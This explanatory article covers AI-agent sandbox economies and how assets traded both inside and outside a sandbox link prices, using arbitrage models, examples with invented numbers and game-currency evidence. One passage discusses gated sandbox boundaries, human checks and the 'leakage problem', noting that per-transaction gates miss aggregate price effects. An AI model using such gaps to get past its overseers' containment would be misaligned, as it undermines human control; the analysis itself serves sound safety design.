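# Assets and credits that could be traded both inside AI agent sandboxes and outside them

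## What a sandbox agent economy is and how a shared asset links its prices to outside prices

A sandbox agent economy, or sandbox economy, is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, partly separated from the human economy. The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed-off space in which a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. A sandbox economy is seldom completely closed off. Agents inside may want computing time that human companies also want, or hold a digital coin that also trades on public exchanges. An item that can be traded both inside and outside a sandbox is a shared asset. If its price differs between the two sides, traders can profit by buying it where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive, which is called arbitrage. Enough of these trades pull the two prices together, and a shortage or crash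 on one side then affects the price on the other. The size of this effect depends heavily on the item.

### AI agents and why they would pay one another

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write of systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct oversight. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a language model plus an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, proposed the sandbox economy as a way of thinking about such systems. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, give the example of an agent that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, finds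 the cheapest propane supplier and arranges the refill.

The propane agent pays a business on a person's behalf, which ordinary commerce can handle. Agents have reason to pay each other when they work for different owners and one holds something scarce that another needs. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a research agent that needs a simulator or dataset belonging to another organisation, whose agent will charge for it. In another example, robot A asks robot B, which is closer to a job, to do it instead. B charges for its time and energy. Before agreeing, B may pay agent C, which tracks where all the robots are, for a summary that helps B judge whether A's offer is fair. In their holiday example, two personal assistants want the same room on the same night. One gives up the room in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

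An agent sometimes hires another agent just to save money. It can split a task into parts and compare the computing bill for doing each part itself with the fee a specialist agent would charge.

Cards and bank transfers are poorly suited to payments this small and frequent, so several companies have built new ways to make them. The best known is x402, an open protocol that lets a server charge for whatever an agent requests and lets the agent's software pay immediately. It revives a long-unused part of the web's original specification. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites agents using x402 to pay for digital services and for access to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. Mastercard launched a service for transactions between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). In *AI agents are shopping like never before*,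 Roberts (2026) describes a demonstration in which the maker of a snack bar gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign, and the agent spends it on images, music, a script and advertising space. Roberts also expects agents to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

It is hard to tell how much of this is agents paying agents. In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe still called adoption early and limited. By October Mastercard's head of product had told Roberts of "a bit of a turning point", but Mastercard has a commercial interest in this market, and most of the activity Roberts describes is agents buying from merchants. Still, the direction seems clear enough. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, anticipates faster, smaller and more numerous payments, with agents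 striking informal deals.

### Two dimensions: where the economy came from and how sealed it is

Tomašev and colleagues sort sandbox economies along two independent dimensions, origin and permeability. Someone may build an agent economy on purpose, for instance to experiment safely, or it may arise spontaneously as people and firms adopt agents. They define permeability as the extent to which developments inside the sandbox can influence the outside, and vice versa.

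*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town whose economy was intentional and nearly sealed. For up to 26 simulated weeks, 100 language-model agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices in a model of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The total stock of money was fixed. Outsiders could not buy anything the agents sold, and they could not lose money from anything that happened in the simulation.

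The opposite case is an economy that nobody planned and that has no barriers around it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that, in practice, this would be the same as agents taking part in the existing human economy. They still call it a "sandbox" so that they can compare this outcome, which they think current trends are leading to, with more enclosed alternatives. Some separation might also arise without being planned, if people and agents find it awkward to transact with each other.

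A sealed economy cannot deliver goods or income to anyone outside it, so any sandbox meant for production will have openings. The paper argues that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless" because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, in ordinary money, for their work to be worth anything to anyone. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the same paper says that higher-risk sectors may require agents to pass through an impermeable sandbox first, and Regmi's town is useful to the people studying it.

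*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, is about dangerous abilities that might emerge from many agents working together. They recommend a sandbox in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. Agents reach external data through vetted gateways, and a human checks consequential outputs such as code execution and financial transactions. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a way for something harmful to get out. They acknowledge this conflict and call it the leakage problem. They also doubt that human checkers could keep up at high volumes.

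A gate that checks transactions one by one for harm has trouble catching price effects. A single purchase of computing time at the going rate is harmless, but ten thousand such purchases may move the rate. A boundary could therefore stop every malicious message while prices inside and outside the sandbox remain closely linked.

Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that results from human choices but that no single actor controls. An operator can forbid withdrawals, but outside prices still affect its platform if the agents there buy an input that the rest of the world also buys.

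### How arbitrage closes a price gap

Suppose a sack of corn costs $10 in one river town and $14 in another town downriver, and carrying a sack downriver costs $1. A trader who buys upriver and sells downriver makes $3 a sack, so traders start shipping corn. For every 100 sacks they ship per week, their buying raises the upriver price by 10 cents and their selling lowers the downriver price by 20 cents.

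| Sacks shipped per week | Upriver price | Downriver price | Gap | Profit on the next sack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 500 | $10.50 | $13.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | $11.00 | $12.00 | $1.00 | none |

At 1,000 sacks a week, the price gap equals the cost of shipping, and nobody gains by shipping more. The prices settle a dollar apart, at the edge of the price band, which is the range within which two prices can differ before arbitrage becomes profitable. If there were no costs or barriers, the price would be the same everywhere, which economists call the law of one price. Real markets fall short of this by varying amounts, so the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) treats market integration as a matter of degree, from completely segmented to perfectly integrated.

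Suppose a new mill opens downriver, and its demand would by itself raise the price there by $3, to $15. The gap is $4 again, so traders ship another 1,000 sacks a week, and prices settle at $12 upriver and $13 downriver. Both towns pay $1 more because of a mill that only one of them has. A bad harvest upriver also raises prices in both towns. If it would by itself add $1.50 to the upriver price, traders cut shipments by 500 sacks, and both prices end up $1 higher. As long as some corn is moving, a shock in either town changes prices in both, even though corn travels only downriver. If the downriver price collapsed to $5, shipping would stop, and the upriver price would fall no further than its old $10 unless someone could carry corn back upriver.

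A shock upriver moves both prices more than an equal shock downriver, because upriver is the deeper market, where a given quantity of trade moves the price less. It took a $3 shock downriver to move both prices by a dollar, while a $1.50 shock upriver was enough. If each sack traded changes the price by u upriver and d downriver, then while corn keeps flowing, a downriver shock of size s moves both prices by s × u/(u + d), and an upriver shock of size s moves both by s × d/(u + d).

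In the river example, the sandbox takes the place of the downriver town, and the wider world is upriver. For most items the outside market will be far deeper, at least at first, so u is tiny compared with d. Outside shocks then reach the sandbox almost in full, while inside shocks barely affect outside prices. Tomašev and colleagues raise the best-known worry about permeable sandboxes, that an event like the 2010 "flash crash" could start among agents and spill over into the real economy. In that crash, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden, severe fall in the stock market. For such a shock to spread through prices alone, agents must make up a large part of the market for the item. They make a similar point when they note that the degree of separation depends on how much of all economic activity runs through the sandbox.

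The textbook mechanism appears in real markets. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) studied fishing communities in Kerala, in southern India, as mobile phones arrived between 1997 and 2001. Once fishermen and wholesalers could compare markets cheaply by phone, price differences between markets shrank dramatically. The study became a standard citation for how phones help development, though the Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* later questioned how representative its findings were. Kerala may well be an unusually clean case, but one such case is enough to show that traders need to see a price gap before they can close it. Agents that can check many markets within seconds should have little trouble seeing these gaps.

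Higher transport costs weaken the link between prices in different markets. McNew found in *Spatial Market Integration* that when the 1993 Mississippi flood raised the cost of transporting corn, regions along the river became significantly less integrated, and less of each region's excess demand was passed on to the others. A sandbox operator who charges a fee for crossing the boundary weakens the link between inside and outside prices in the same way.

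However, blocking trade in one good between a sandbox and the outside may not be enough to separate their prices. The eastern, western and Texas electricity systems in the United States cannot trade power with each other, but natural gas, which power stations burn, moves freely among them. *The Extent of the Market and Integration through Factor Markets* reports that shocks to electricity in one region reached the others through gas. The resulting integration was modest, but it came from a shared input alone. Similarly, a sandbox whose agents sell nothing to outsiders may still buy computing time from the same suppliers as everyone else, which could link its prices to outside prices.

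All of this assumes that sellers change their prices when demand changes, but in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town they hardly ever did. When the experimenters multiplied tourist demand by twelve, business revenue rose 4.62 times, partly because more businesses were trading but mostly because each one took in more. Yet the agents repriced only 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus, and wages did not measurably move. An arbitrageur could keep buying from such sellers at the old price until supplies ran out, so the outside shock would increase sales inside the sandbox long before it raised prices. A market with even a few trading programs built to exploit small price gaps, rather than only simulated shopkeepers, would probably behave quite differently. We would therefore need to find out which kind of agent sets prices in a given sandbox, since this could matter as much as how tightly the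 sandbox restricts outside trade.

### The word "token", and the items that might cross

The word "token" has three meanings that can all come up in a single transaction by an agent. To a model provider, a token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. In computer security, a token is a string of characters that grants access. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, uses a related sense when it says that Mastercard's agents pay with "tokenized payment credentials". On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly, a token is a unit that people own and transfer. Davidovic and Tourpe distinguish the text and blockchain meanings in a footnote. From here on, "token" means only the billed unit of text, "API key" means the access credential, and "coin" means the blockchain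 unit.

Several kinds of item could serve as shared assets. A sandbox may issue its own currency, which Tomašev and colleagues favour exploring as a way to partly insulate the sandbox. Agents need computing time and inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output. They can pay for inference with inference credits, which are prepaid or granted balances with a provider, or get it through someone else's API key. They can also both use and produce datasets and code. Cryptocurrencies already trade worldwide, including stablecoins, which are designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Claims on services in the human world, such as a hotel booking, a delivery or an hour of a person's work, could also be shared assets.

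## Convertibility, storability and verifiability, and how each changes the price link

Shipping a sack of corn between the two river towns cost $1, so prices there could differ by up to $1 before shipping became profitable. The cost of moving an inference credit into a sandbox is harder to calculate. The provider may cancel the credit during the transfer, the credit may expire before anyone spends it, or it may have been worthless when the trader bought it. The size of these losses depends on the item's convertibility, storability and verifiability. Economists have studied similar properties, mostly to explain why people accept some things as money and refuse others.

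Both river towns also priced corn in dollars. If a sandbox has its own currency that cannot be moved outside, a trader needs at least two shared assets to take a profit out.

### Convertibility

Convertibility is how cheaply, legally and reliably traders can exchange an item across the sandbox boundary. It can differ by direction, because an operator may let credits in but not out. We can measure it as the share of an item's value that a trader expects to keep after crossing, excluding losses from delay or fakes. If the fee for crossing is 5% and the operator seizes one shipment in ten, convertibility in that direction is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

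Liquidity is a separate property, the ease with which an owner can sell an item at the going price within one market. Menger's *On the Origins of Money* (1892) explained money through differences in what his translator called the "saleableness" of goods. He measured it by the loss a buyer takes when forced to resell a good at once in the same market. The loss was a few pence for corn or cotton, a considerable percentage for large lots of cloth or silk, and far worse for anyone who suddenly had to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings. Menger treated limits of place separately. A good that sells easily in one town may not reach the next because it costs too much to transport relative to its value, because the authorities restrict trade in it, or because no arbitrage connects the two markets.

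Convertibility is separate from liquidity. Bitcoin could be highly liquid inside a sandbox and still have no outward convertibility if the operator blocks withdrawals. A specialised dataset might be free to move across the boundary but have only two buyers a year. Liquidity still affects arbitrageurs, because they have to sell the asset once they have moved it, so the gap between buying and selling prices should be counted as a cost along with the fees.

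Convertibility also differs from legal transferability, which is whether law and contract allow an owner to pass an item on. Suppose a provider forbids the resale of credits but detects only one sale in ten and cancels those credits. Traders can still move credits across the sandbox boundary, at an expected loss of 10%. A right to withdraw, meanwhile, is worth little if the operator takes six months to process each request. Enforcement therefore matters more for prices than the written rules do. But a ban has a larger effect than its detection rate suggests, because large companies may obey it anyway to protect their reputations, which leaves the trade to people with less money.

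### Storability

Storability is how much a unit held for a given period is worth at the end of it, after subtracting storage costs, compared with a fresh unit. Price stability is how little the price of a fresh unit changes over that period. The price of bitcoin might halve in a year, but bitcoin stores perfectly because a coin bought in January is worth as much in December as any other coin. A credit that expires after 30 days is worth nothing on day 31, though the price of new credits may be steady.

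Storability matters to a trader only for as long as a trade takes. An item that loses 1% of its value a day keeps about 93% of its value after a week and nearly all of it after ten minutes. Agents that complete a round trip in seconds could therefore arbitrage items that would spoil before a slower trader could sell them. Requiring human approval for withdrawals would lengthen the trade, so this safety check could weaken the price link even if it blocked no trades. Menger also listed the rate of interest among the limits that time places on a good, and interest affects these trades since a trader's money is tied up while the goods are in transit.

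Price swings also add risk, because the gap that a trader set out to exploit may close or reverse before the goods arrive. It may equally widen, so price swings need not reduce the average profit, but a cautious trader will want a larger gap before starting.

Kiyotaki and Wright's *On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (1989) presents a classic model of how storage costs affect which goods people will hold between trades. People specialise in what they make and consume, and they meet at random. Which goods become money depends both on the goods' properties and on what people believe others will accept. QuantEcon's online lecture *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* sets out a version with three goods and three types of person. Each type wants one good and makes another, and no two types each make what the other wants. Everybody can store one unit at a time, at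 a cost that depends on the good.

An item that keeps badly can still circulate if it changes hands quickly enough. In one equilibrium, only the good that is cheapest to store circulates as money. In the other, some people also accept the good that is most expensive to store, because they expect to pass it on soon. When only the cheapest good circulates, accepting the most expensive one raises their chance of meeting someone who will trade them what they want from one in six to one in three per period. Accepting it is therefore worthwhile if the extra storage cost per period is less than a sixth of the value of the good they want.

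The lecture then rebuilds a 1990 experiment by Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, who replaced the rational people in the model with simple learning programs. Each program started with arbitrary rules and tracked which ones had worked. Where the model had both equilibria, the programs settled on the good with the lowest storage cost. They also learned to accept an intrinsically worthless object that cost nothing to store. These programs were lists of if-then rules, so they are weak evidence about language-model agents. Still, it seems a reasonable first guess that agents in a sandbox will hold whatever costs least to store between trades.

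### Verifiability of ownership and of quality

Verifiability is how easily and reliably a buyer can check that an item is what the seller says it is. The buyer needs to know whether the seller has the right to pass the item on and whether the item is any good. In *Information, Liquidity, Asset Prices, and Monetary Policy*, Lester, Postlewaite and Wright (2012) model assets as acceptable in exchange only to the extent that people can recognise them. They treat each asset as a claim on a tree that bears fruit. In a 2010 draft, Lester and colleagues describe a counterfeit as a bad claim to a good tree, and a lemon as a good claim to a bad tree. For example, a forged share in a profitable company is a counterfeit, and a genuine share in a company with no future profits is a lemon.

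The distinction makes no difference in their model, because the buyer ends up with nothing either way. It matters for the items here, because one check may be easy and the other nearly impossible. A buyer can test an API key by sending a request, but a successful reply does not show whether the seller stole the key or sold copies to other people. With a dataset, the reverse can be true, since a digital signature may prove who produced the file while its errors come to light only after weeks of use. A blockchain ledger shows who holds a stablecoin, but not whether its issuer has the dollars to redeem it.

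Hidden quality can stop trade altogether. Akerlof (1970) showed this in *The Market for "Lemons"* with an example about used cars, adapted here in dollars. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with all values equally common, and buyers would pay 50% more than the owner's value for any car if they could see its quality. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at $1,000 or less. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average car still for sale is worth about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no car is sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out, as well as what cheated buyers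 lose.

Something similar could happen with resold credits. A holder whose credits are sound can use them, while one who expects the provider to cancel them has a strong reason to sell. If buyers respond by offering less, more of the honest sellers drop out.

In Lester and colleagues' model, people can pay to learn how to recognise an asset. When more people can recognise it, it becomes more useful in trade and its price rises, which gives others more reason to learn. Because of this feedback, a small change in the cost of checking can greatly affect whether an asset circulates. They suggest, cautiously, that the feedback worked in reverse during the financial crisis, when mortgage-backed securities became hard to value. The discount that lenders applied to the safer "agency" securities when taking them as collateral rose from 2.5% in spring 2007 to 8.5% in autumn 2008.

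### Why a round trip needs two shared assets

In an invented example, a sandbox's currency can never leave it, and an inference credit costs $0.60 outside and 8 units of that currency inside. The two prices can't be compared, because a unit has no price in dollars. A trader who buys 1,000 credits for $600 and sells them inside receives 8,000 units. If only credits can leave the sandbox, the trader can at best buy back the same 1,000 credits and take them out, minus two sets of fees. The trade makes sense only for someone who wants to spend the units inside.

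If a stablecoin that costs $1 outside and 10 units inside can also cross, the trader can spend the 8,000 units on 800 stablecoins and take them out, turning $600 into $800, a gross gain of 33%. The trader gains because selling credits inside brings in units at 7.5 cents each, while buying stablecoins uses them at 10 cents each. Each shared asset implies an exchange rate between the unit and the dollar, and arbitrage pulls these rates together once there are at least two to compare.

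Arbitrage does not determine the general price level inside a sandbox. If the operator issued enough currency to double every inside price, the credit would cost 16 units and the stablecoin 20, and the round trip would be just as profitable as before. A currency that cannot leave the sandbox can therefore keep the general price level inside separate from prices outside, but relative prices are exposed to outside prices as soon as two shared assets can move in and out.

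In *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, Makarov and Schoar (2019) found that bitcoin cost on average over 15% more in South Korea than in the United States from December 2017 to early February 2018, during the cryptocurrency boom, and 40% more for several days. Anyone could send bitcoin to Korea and sell it there, but that left them holding Korean won. Residents and companies moving more than $50,000 a year out of the country had to explain the transfer to the authorities, who might refuse it. Profits became "stuck", as Makarov and Schoar put it, and the capital available for arbitrage ran short.

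A trader could, however, sell bitcoin for won, use the won to buy ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, and send the ethereum abroad. This would not capture the premium, because both coins were expensive in won by about the same proportion. Over a period when the bitcoin price in ordinary money differed by more than 20% between the two countries, the price of ethereum in bitcoin differed by only 3% on average. This pattern is expected when goods can move across borders and the local money cannot. Makarov and Schoar found the size of the premium surprising, because the controls only partly kept won from leaving the country and large institutions should have been able to get around them. But trading fees were far too small to explain the premium, and price gaps also tended to move together when two countries both had strict capital controls.

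Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might exchange a sandbox currency for ordinary money to get a budget for computing or real-world action. They want this exchange regulated, perhaps with some human oversight, so that it does not make the sandbox more permeable than intended. The Korean case suggests that supervising the currency exchange would not be enough. If credits and stablecoins can both cross the sandbox boundary freely, traders can bypass the exchange, and the price of credits in stablecoins inside the sandbox will follow the price outside.

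### The price band for two shared assets

The two shared assets are X and Y, and r is the price of X in units of Y. In the example, X is the credit and Y is the stablecoin, so r is 0.60 outside the sandbox and 8/10 = 0.80 inside.

Suppose a trader starts outside with one unit of Y, uses it to buy X, takes X inside, sells it for sandbox currency, buys Y with the proceeds and takes Y out. If nothing is lost along the way, the trader ends up with r(inside)/r(outside) units of Y. If a share c of the value is lost, the trader ends up with (1 − c) × r(inside)/r(outside), which is more than one unit only if r(inside)/r(outside) is above 1/(1 − c).

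When X is cheaper inside, the trade runs the other way, with Y going in and X coming out. If that route loses a share c′, it pays only when r(inside)/r(outside) is below 1 − c′. Arbitrage is therefore unprofitable as long as

1 − c′ ≤ r(inside)/r(outside) ≤ 1/(1 − c).

Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, derived a band of the same form for Uniswap, a blockchain program that swaps one coin for another from its own reserves. The trading fee is the only cost in their calculation and is the same in both directions. A 1% fee lets the Uniswap price stray about 1% above or below the price on a large outside market. For the round trip through a sandbox, the losses are more varied:

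If c is the expected share of value lost to fees, seizure, waiting and fakes, then 1 − c = (1 − fee) × (1 − chance of seizure) × (share of value surviving the wait) × (1 − expected loss to fakes).

The fees and the chance of seizure reflect convertibility, the share that survives the wait reflects storability, and the loss to fakes reflects verifiability. Each factor covers the whole trip, so the fees include the cost of selling X and buying Y inside as well as the cost of crossing twice. The expected loss to fakes includes both the worthless credits the trader may buy and the lower price that buyers inside will pay for good credits if they can't tell them from bad ones.

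Suppose fees take 5%, the chance of seizure is 10%, and the transfer is too quick for anything to expire. The table compares two levels of losses from fakes, again with invented numbers.

| | 15% lost to fakes | 2% lost to fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share left after fees | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share left after seizures | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share left after the wait | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share left after fakes | 0.85 | 0.98 |
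| Product, 1 − c | 0.727 | 0.838 |
| Product × gross return of 1.333 | 0.969 | 1.117 |
| Result | 3% loss | 12% gain |
| Upper edge of the band, 1/(1 − c) | 1.38 | 1.19 |

When traders lose 15% to fakes, credits can cost a third more inside the sandbox than outside, relative to stablecoins, without giving anyone a reason to trade on the difference. If the loss falls to 2%, traders keep bringing credits in until the ratio of the inside price to the outside price falls from 1.33 to 1.19. The inside price is then about 0.72 stablecoins per credit if the outside price does not move. Better testing of credits is enough to cause this, with no change at the boundary. Even if a sandbox operator sets fees and seizure rates carefully, the price link could tighten because an outside company starts selling a good verification service.

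The formula multiplies the losses as though they were independent, but stolen credits are probably the ones providers are most likely to cancel. Counting the same credit as both fake and seized would overstate the loss. The formula also uses averages, so it suits a trader who makes thousands of small trips better than one who stakes everything on a single large shipment. Finally, it treats the loss to fakes as fixed, but in Akerlof's market the share of bad goods rises as the price falls, so a 15% loss could grow until the market closes.

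Traders also face different values of c. Akerlof observed that merchants are people who can identify and guarantee quality, and can therefore earn the difference between what sellers ask and what buyers would pay. In a sandbox, the trader with the lowest losses sets the edge of the band, if that trader has enough capital to move the price. A band calculated from an average participant's costs would be too wide.

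### Ceilings without floors

When X can enter the sandbox but cannot leave, c′ equals 1 and the lower edge of the band drops to zero. Arbitrage still limits how high X's price can rise inside, but it no longer stops the price from falling.

The same thing happens when a company sells credits and never redeems them, whether or not a sandbox is involved. Suppose a provider sells credits to anyone for $1 each. Nobody will pay a reseller $1.05, so the resale price cannot stay above $1. But the provider will not buy credits back, so holders who want to sell have to lower their price until another user will take them. If the provider bought credits back at a fixed price, the resale price would have a floor.

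| What the issuer does | Ceiling on the resale price | Floor under the resale price |
|---|---|---|
| Sells at $1, never redeems | $1 | none |
| Redeems at $0.90, sells no more | none | $0.90 |
| Sells at $1 and redeems at $0.90 | $1 | $0.90 |
| Neither sells nor redeems | none | none |

A credit without a redemption price can still be worth something because people can spend it. A company about to buy $10,000 of inference should be willing to buy 10,000 second-hand credits instead if the discount makes up for the risk and trouble. This demand supports the price only while there are enough such companies and the credits haven't expired. Resold inference credits sell below face value.

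A price ceiling without a floor makes the resale price respond differently to rises and falls in demand. When demand for credits surges, the resale price rises no higher than the provider's official price of $1, because the provider supplies the extra credits at that price. When demand slumps, nothing stops the resale price from falling. The link between the two prices is strong only when they are close. If credits are reselling at $0.60, raising the official price from $1 to $1.10 may barely affect the resale price.

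The ceiling also depends on the provider selling to everyone in any quantity. If it rations sales during a shortage, or refuses to deal with agents from a particular sandbox, those shut out may well pay a reseller more than $1.

### Limits on volume

The 12% gain in the example applies only to the first few credits, because each sale inside lowers the price. Suppose the inside market is a Uniswap-type pool holding 10,000 credits and 8,000 stablecoins. Ignoring the pool's fee, the product of the two quantities stays constant, and the price is the ratio between them, here 0.80 stablecoins per credit. If all the losses occur on the way in, a trader who wants to deliver 570 credits has to buy about 680 outside, for $408. Selling the 570 brings in roughly 431 stablecoins, a profit of about $23, and lowers the price to 0.72, the edge of the band, where the opportunity ends.

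A pool ten times as large would have absorbed ten times as many credits for the same fall in price, and the profit would have been ten times as large. Angeris and colleagues show that the cost of deliberately pushing such a market's price away from the outside price also grows in proportion to its reserves. In a small sandbox market, a few hundred dollars of trade can close the gap between the inside and outside prices, but the profit may be too small for anyone to bother writing the software to collect it.

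Poor verifiability can also limit trading volume. When fakes cost nothing to make, sellers in the model of Lester and colleagues refuse every asset they cannot recognise. When faking has a fixed cost, they accept such assets up to a limit. If a convincing forgery costs $50 to set up, an offer of $20 is believable because no one would spend $50 to cheat someone out of $20, but an offer of $5,000 is not. *Information and Liquidity*, a discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland that extends the model, finds that the possibility of counterfeiting has effects even though nobody counterfeits anything in equilibrium. However, each person in these models makes at most one such trade per period. An agent could try the same forgery on thousands of counterparties within minutes and spread the $50 across all of them, so a cap on each deal would probably protect sellers much less.

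An operator can also cap volume directly, for example by limiting withdrawals per day, and this can affect prices quite differently from a fee. In the river example, an extra toll of $1.50 a sack or a limit of 500 sacks a week would cut weekly shipments from 1,000 to 500 and lead to the same prices. The two policies would lead to different prices once the new mill opened downriver and added $3 to the price there.

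| | Prices before the mill (upriver, downriver) | Prices after the mill (upriver, downriver) |
|---|---|---|
| Toll of $1.50 a sack | $10.50, $13.00 | $11.50, $14.00 |
| Cap of 500 sacks a week | $10.50, $13.00 | $10.50, $16.00 |

With the toll, the mill still adds $1 to the price in both towns. With the cap, traders can't ship any more, so the downriver price absorbs the whole shock and the upriver price doesn't move. A fee widens the band but lets shocks through in full once prices reach its edge. A cap that traders are already hitting blocks shocks in both directions, unless a shock is large enough to make them ship less than the cap allows. For an operator who mainly fears a crash spreading across the boundary, caps are therefore a better first option than fees, though inside and outside prices may stay far apart for long periods.

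## Currencies issued inside a sandbox, and the evidence from online games

A sandbox operator has more control over its own currency than over any other item. It decides how many units exist, who may hold them and whether anyone can exchange them for dollars. This control could help the operator partly insulate the sandbox, which Tomašev and colleagues see as an advantage of such currencies. If frantic bidding multiplied every price inside the sandbox by ten, people holding its currency would bear the loss, and people who held only dollars would lose nothing.

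They envisage that units could be exchanged for ordinary money in either direction. A company could buy units with dollars to give its agents a "compute budget" inside the sandbox, and an agent that had earned units could turn them into a "real-world action budget", for instance to pay for a hotel room. An operator might allow one exchange and forbid the other.

Their proposal to give every user the same starting amount of agent currency is hard to reconcile with free exchange. The aim is for all users' agents to have equal purchasing power when they bid for computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division of resources fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. But if the operator sells units for dollars, a rich user can buy more before the auction starts. If the operator bans such sales,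 users who want more units have a reason to buy them unofficially, which has proved hard to stop in online games.

### Closed, one-way and two-way currencies

The European Central Bank's *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) divides the currencies issued by games and social networks into three types, according to how they connect to ordinary money.

| Type | Can users buy it with dollars? | Can users sell it for dollars? | Example in 2012 |
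|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | World of Warcraft gold |
| One-way | Yes | No | Facebook Credits, at $0.10 each |
| Two-way | Yes | Yes | Linden dollars |

People may not follow these official rules. The ECB classed World of Warcraft gold as a closed currency but noted that it seemed to have a black market.

It also considered whether a currency buys anything useful outside the system that issues it. Frequent-flyer miles buy real flights even though they can't be exchanged back into money, while Linden dollars could be exchanged both ways but in principle bought only virtual goods. For a sandbox, what the currency buys can matter as much as whether anyone can exchange it. Suppose an agent cannot sell its units for dollars but can spend them on computing time that its owner would otherwise have bought. Each unit then has a dollar value because it saves the owner money.

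### Economy of Minds, a closed currency

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a closed currency for small groups of AI agents that work on a task together. Agents use the money to bid for the right to take the next step. Each agent may bid only when its own condition is met, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward from the task. The first agent to act pays the house.

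Suppose a planning agent bids 2 and wins the first step. A second agent then bids 5, takes over and solves the problem for a reward of 10. The planner paid 2 and received the second agent's 5, so it gains 3 without collecting any of the reward itself. It profits because it left the problem in a state that another agent would pay for. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The system deletes agents whose balance falls below zero, replaces them with revised versions and makes variants of the richest ones.

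On a set of mathematics problems, the best run with groups built on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% accuracy to 57.0%. The average was 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% scored by a single agent using the same model without the group's restrictions. The results on financial research questions are more convincing, because even the average of 52.5% beat the single agent's 45.0%. Removing the auctions lowered that average only to 48.0%, but it fell to 26.0% when Qi and colleagues stopped adding revised versions of failed agents. The money therefore seems to have been more useful as a record of which agents to keep than as a way to buy turns.

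This money cannot have an outside price, because nobody outside the system can hold it and it buys only a turn at a task that outsiders are not working on. Its scale is also arbitrary. If the researchers had multiplied every bid, reward, rent and starting balance by ten, the same agents would have won the same auctions and gone bankrupt at the same moments. John (2026) explains in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the researchers treat prices as signals of which agents are best suited to help, and do not aim to fully replicate a real economy.

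The agents run on hardware that costs dollars, but the researchers pay for it, and the rent is a number they chose. If they instead charged each agent for the dollar cost of its model use, they would have to pick an exchange rate, which would give the money its first link to an outside price. Payments stop once training ends, but an outsider might still want to buy the trained team, which is mostly a set of prompts and could be exported as a file.

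### PLEX, a claim on playing time

Online games have tried both one-way and two-way designs with paying customers. EVE Online is a space game with a large player-run economy and a currency called ISK. Its maker sells an item called PLEX for cash. According to the Epic Games Store's *EVE Online* listing, players can trade PLEX for ISK or spend it on services such as Omega, the game's paid membership. Players can therefore use dollars to get ISK, or earn ISK in the game and use it to pay for membership. There is no official way to turn ISK or PLEX back into cash.

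A month of Omega in EVE Online normally costs 500 PLEX, judging by a July 2025 offer of 425 PLEX at 15% off. The Nosy Gamer, a blog that has followed the game's economy for years, quotes the offer in *A Second PLEX-Related Sale Pops Up In EVE Online* (2025).

In EVE Online's *Global PLEX Market and Friction-Free Trade* (2025), the game's maker called itself "a central bank of sorts" and complained that players were hoarding PLEX as an investment. PLEX is the only item in the game with a direct tie to real-world money, and it costs nothing to store. Players traded it in separate regional markets, most of them shallow, and some made a living from arbitrage. The maker ruled out taxing players' stocks of PLEX and instead merged the regional markets into one. The merged market opened on 7 July, according to EVE Online's *Global PLEX Market Now Live* (2025).

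The average price of PLEX then fell from 6 million ISK in July to 5 million by mid-November, according to The Nosy Gamer's *A Quick Look At EVE Online's Global PLEX Market* (2025). It was about 4.8 million at the end of December. The cost of a month of Omega therefore fell from 3 billion ISK to 2.4 billion.

The merger may not fully explain the fall in PLEX's price. The game's maker had also been giving players more PLEX through daily goals and events, and the price fell over several months, whereas merging the markets should have removed regional price gaps almost immediately. The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026) reports that the ISK supply grew 7.3% in the last quarter of the year. That growth should have raised prices in ISK, so whatever lowered the price of PLEX more than offset it.

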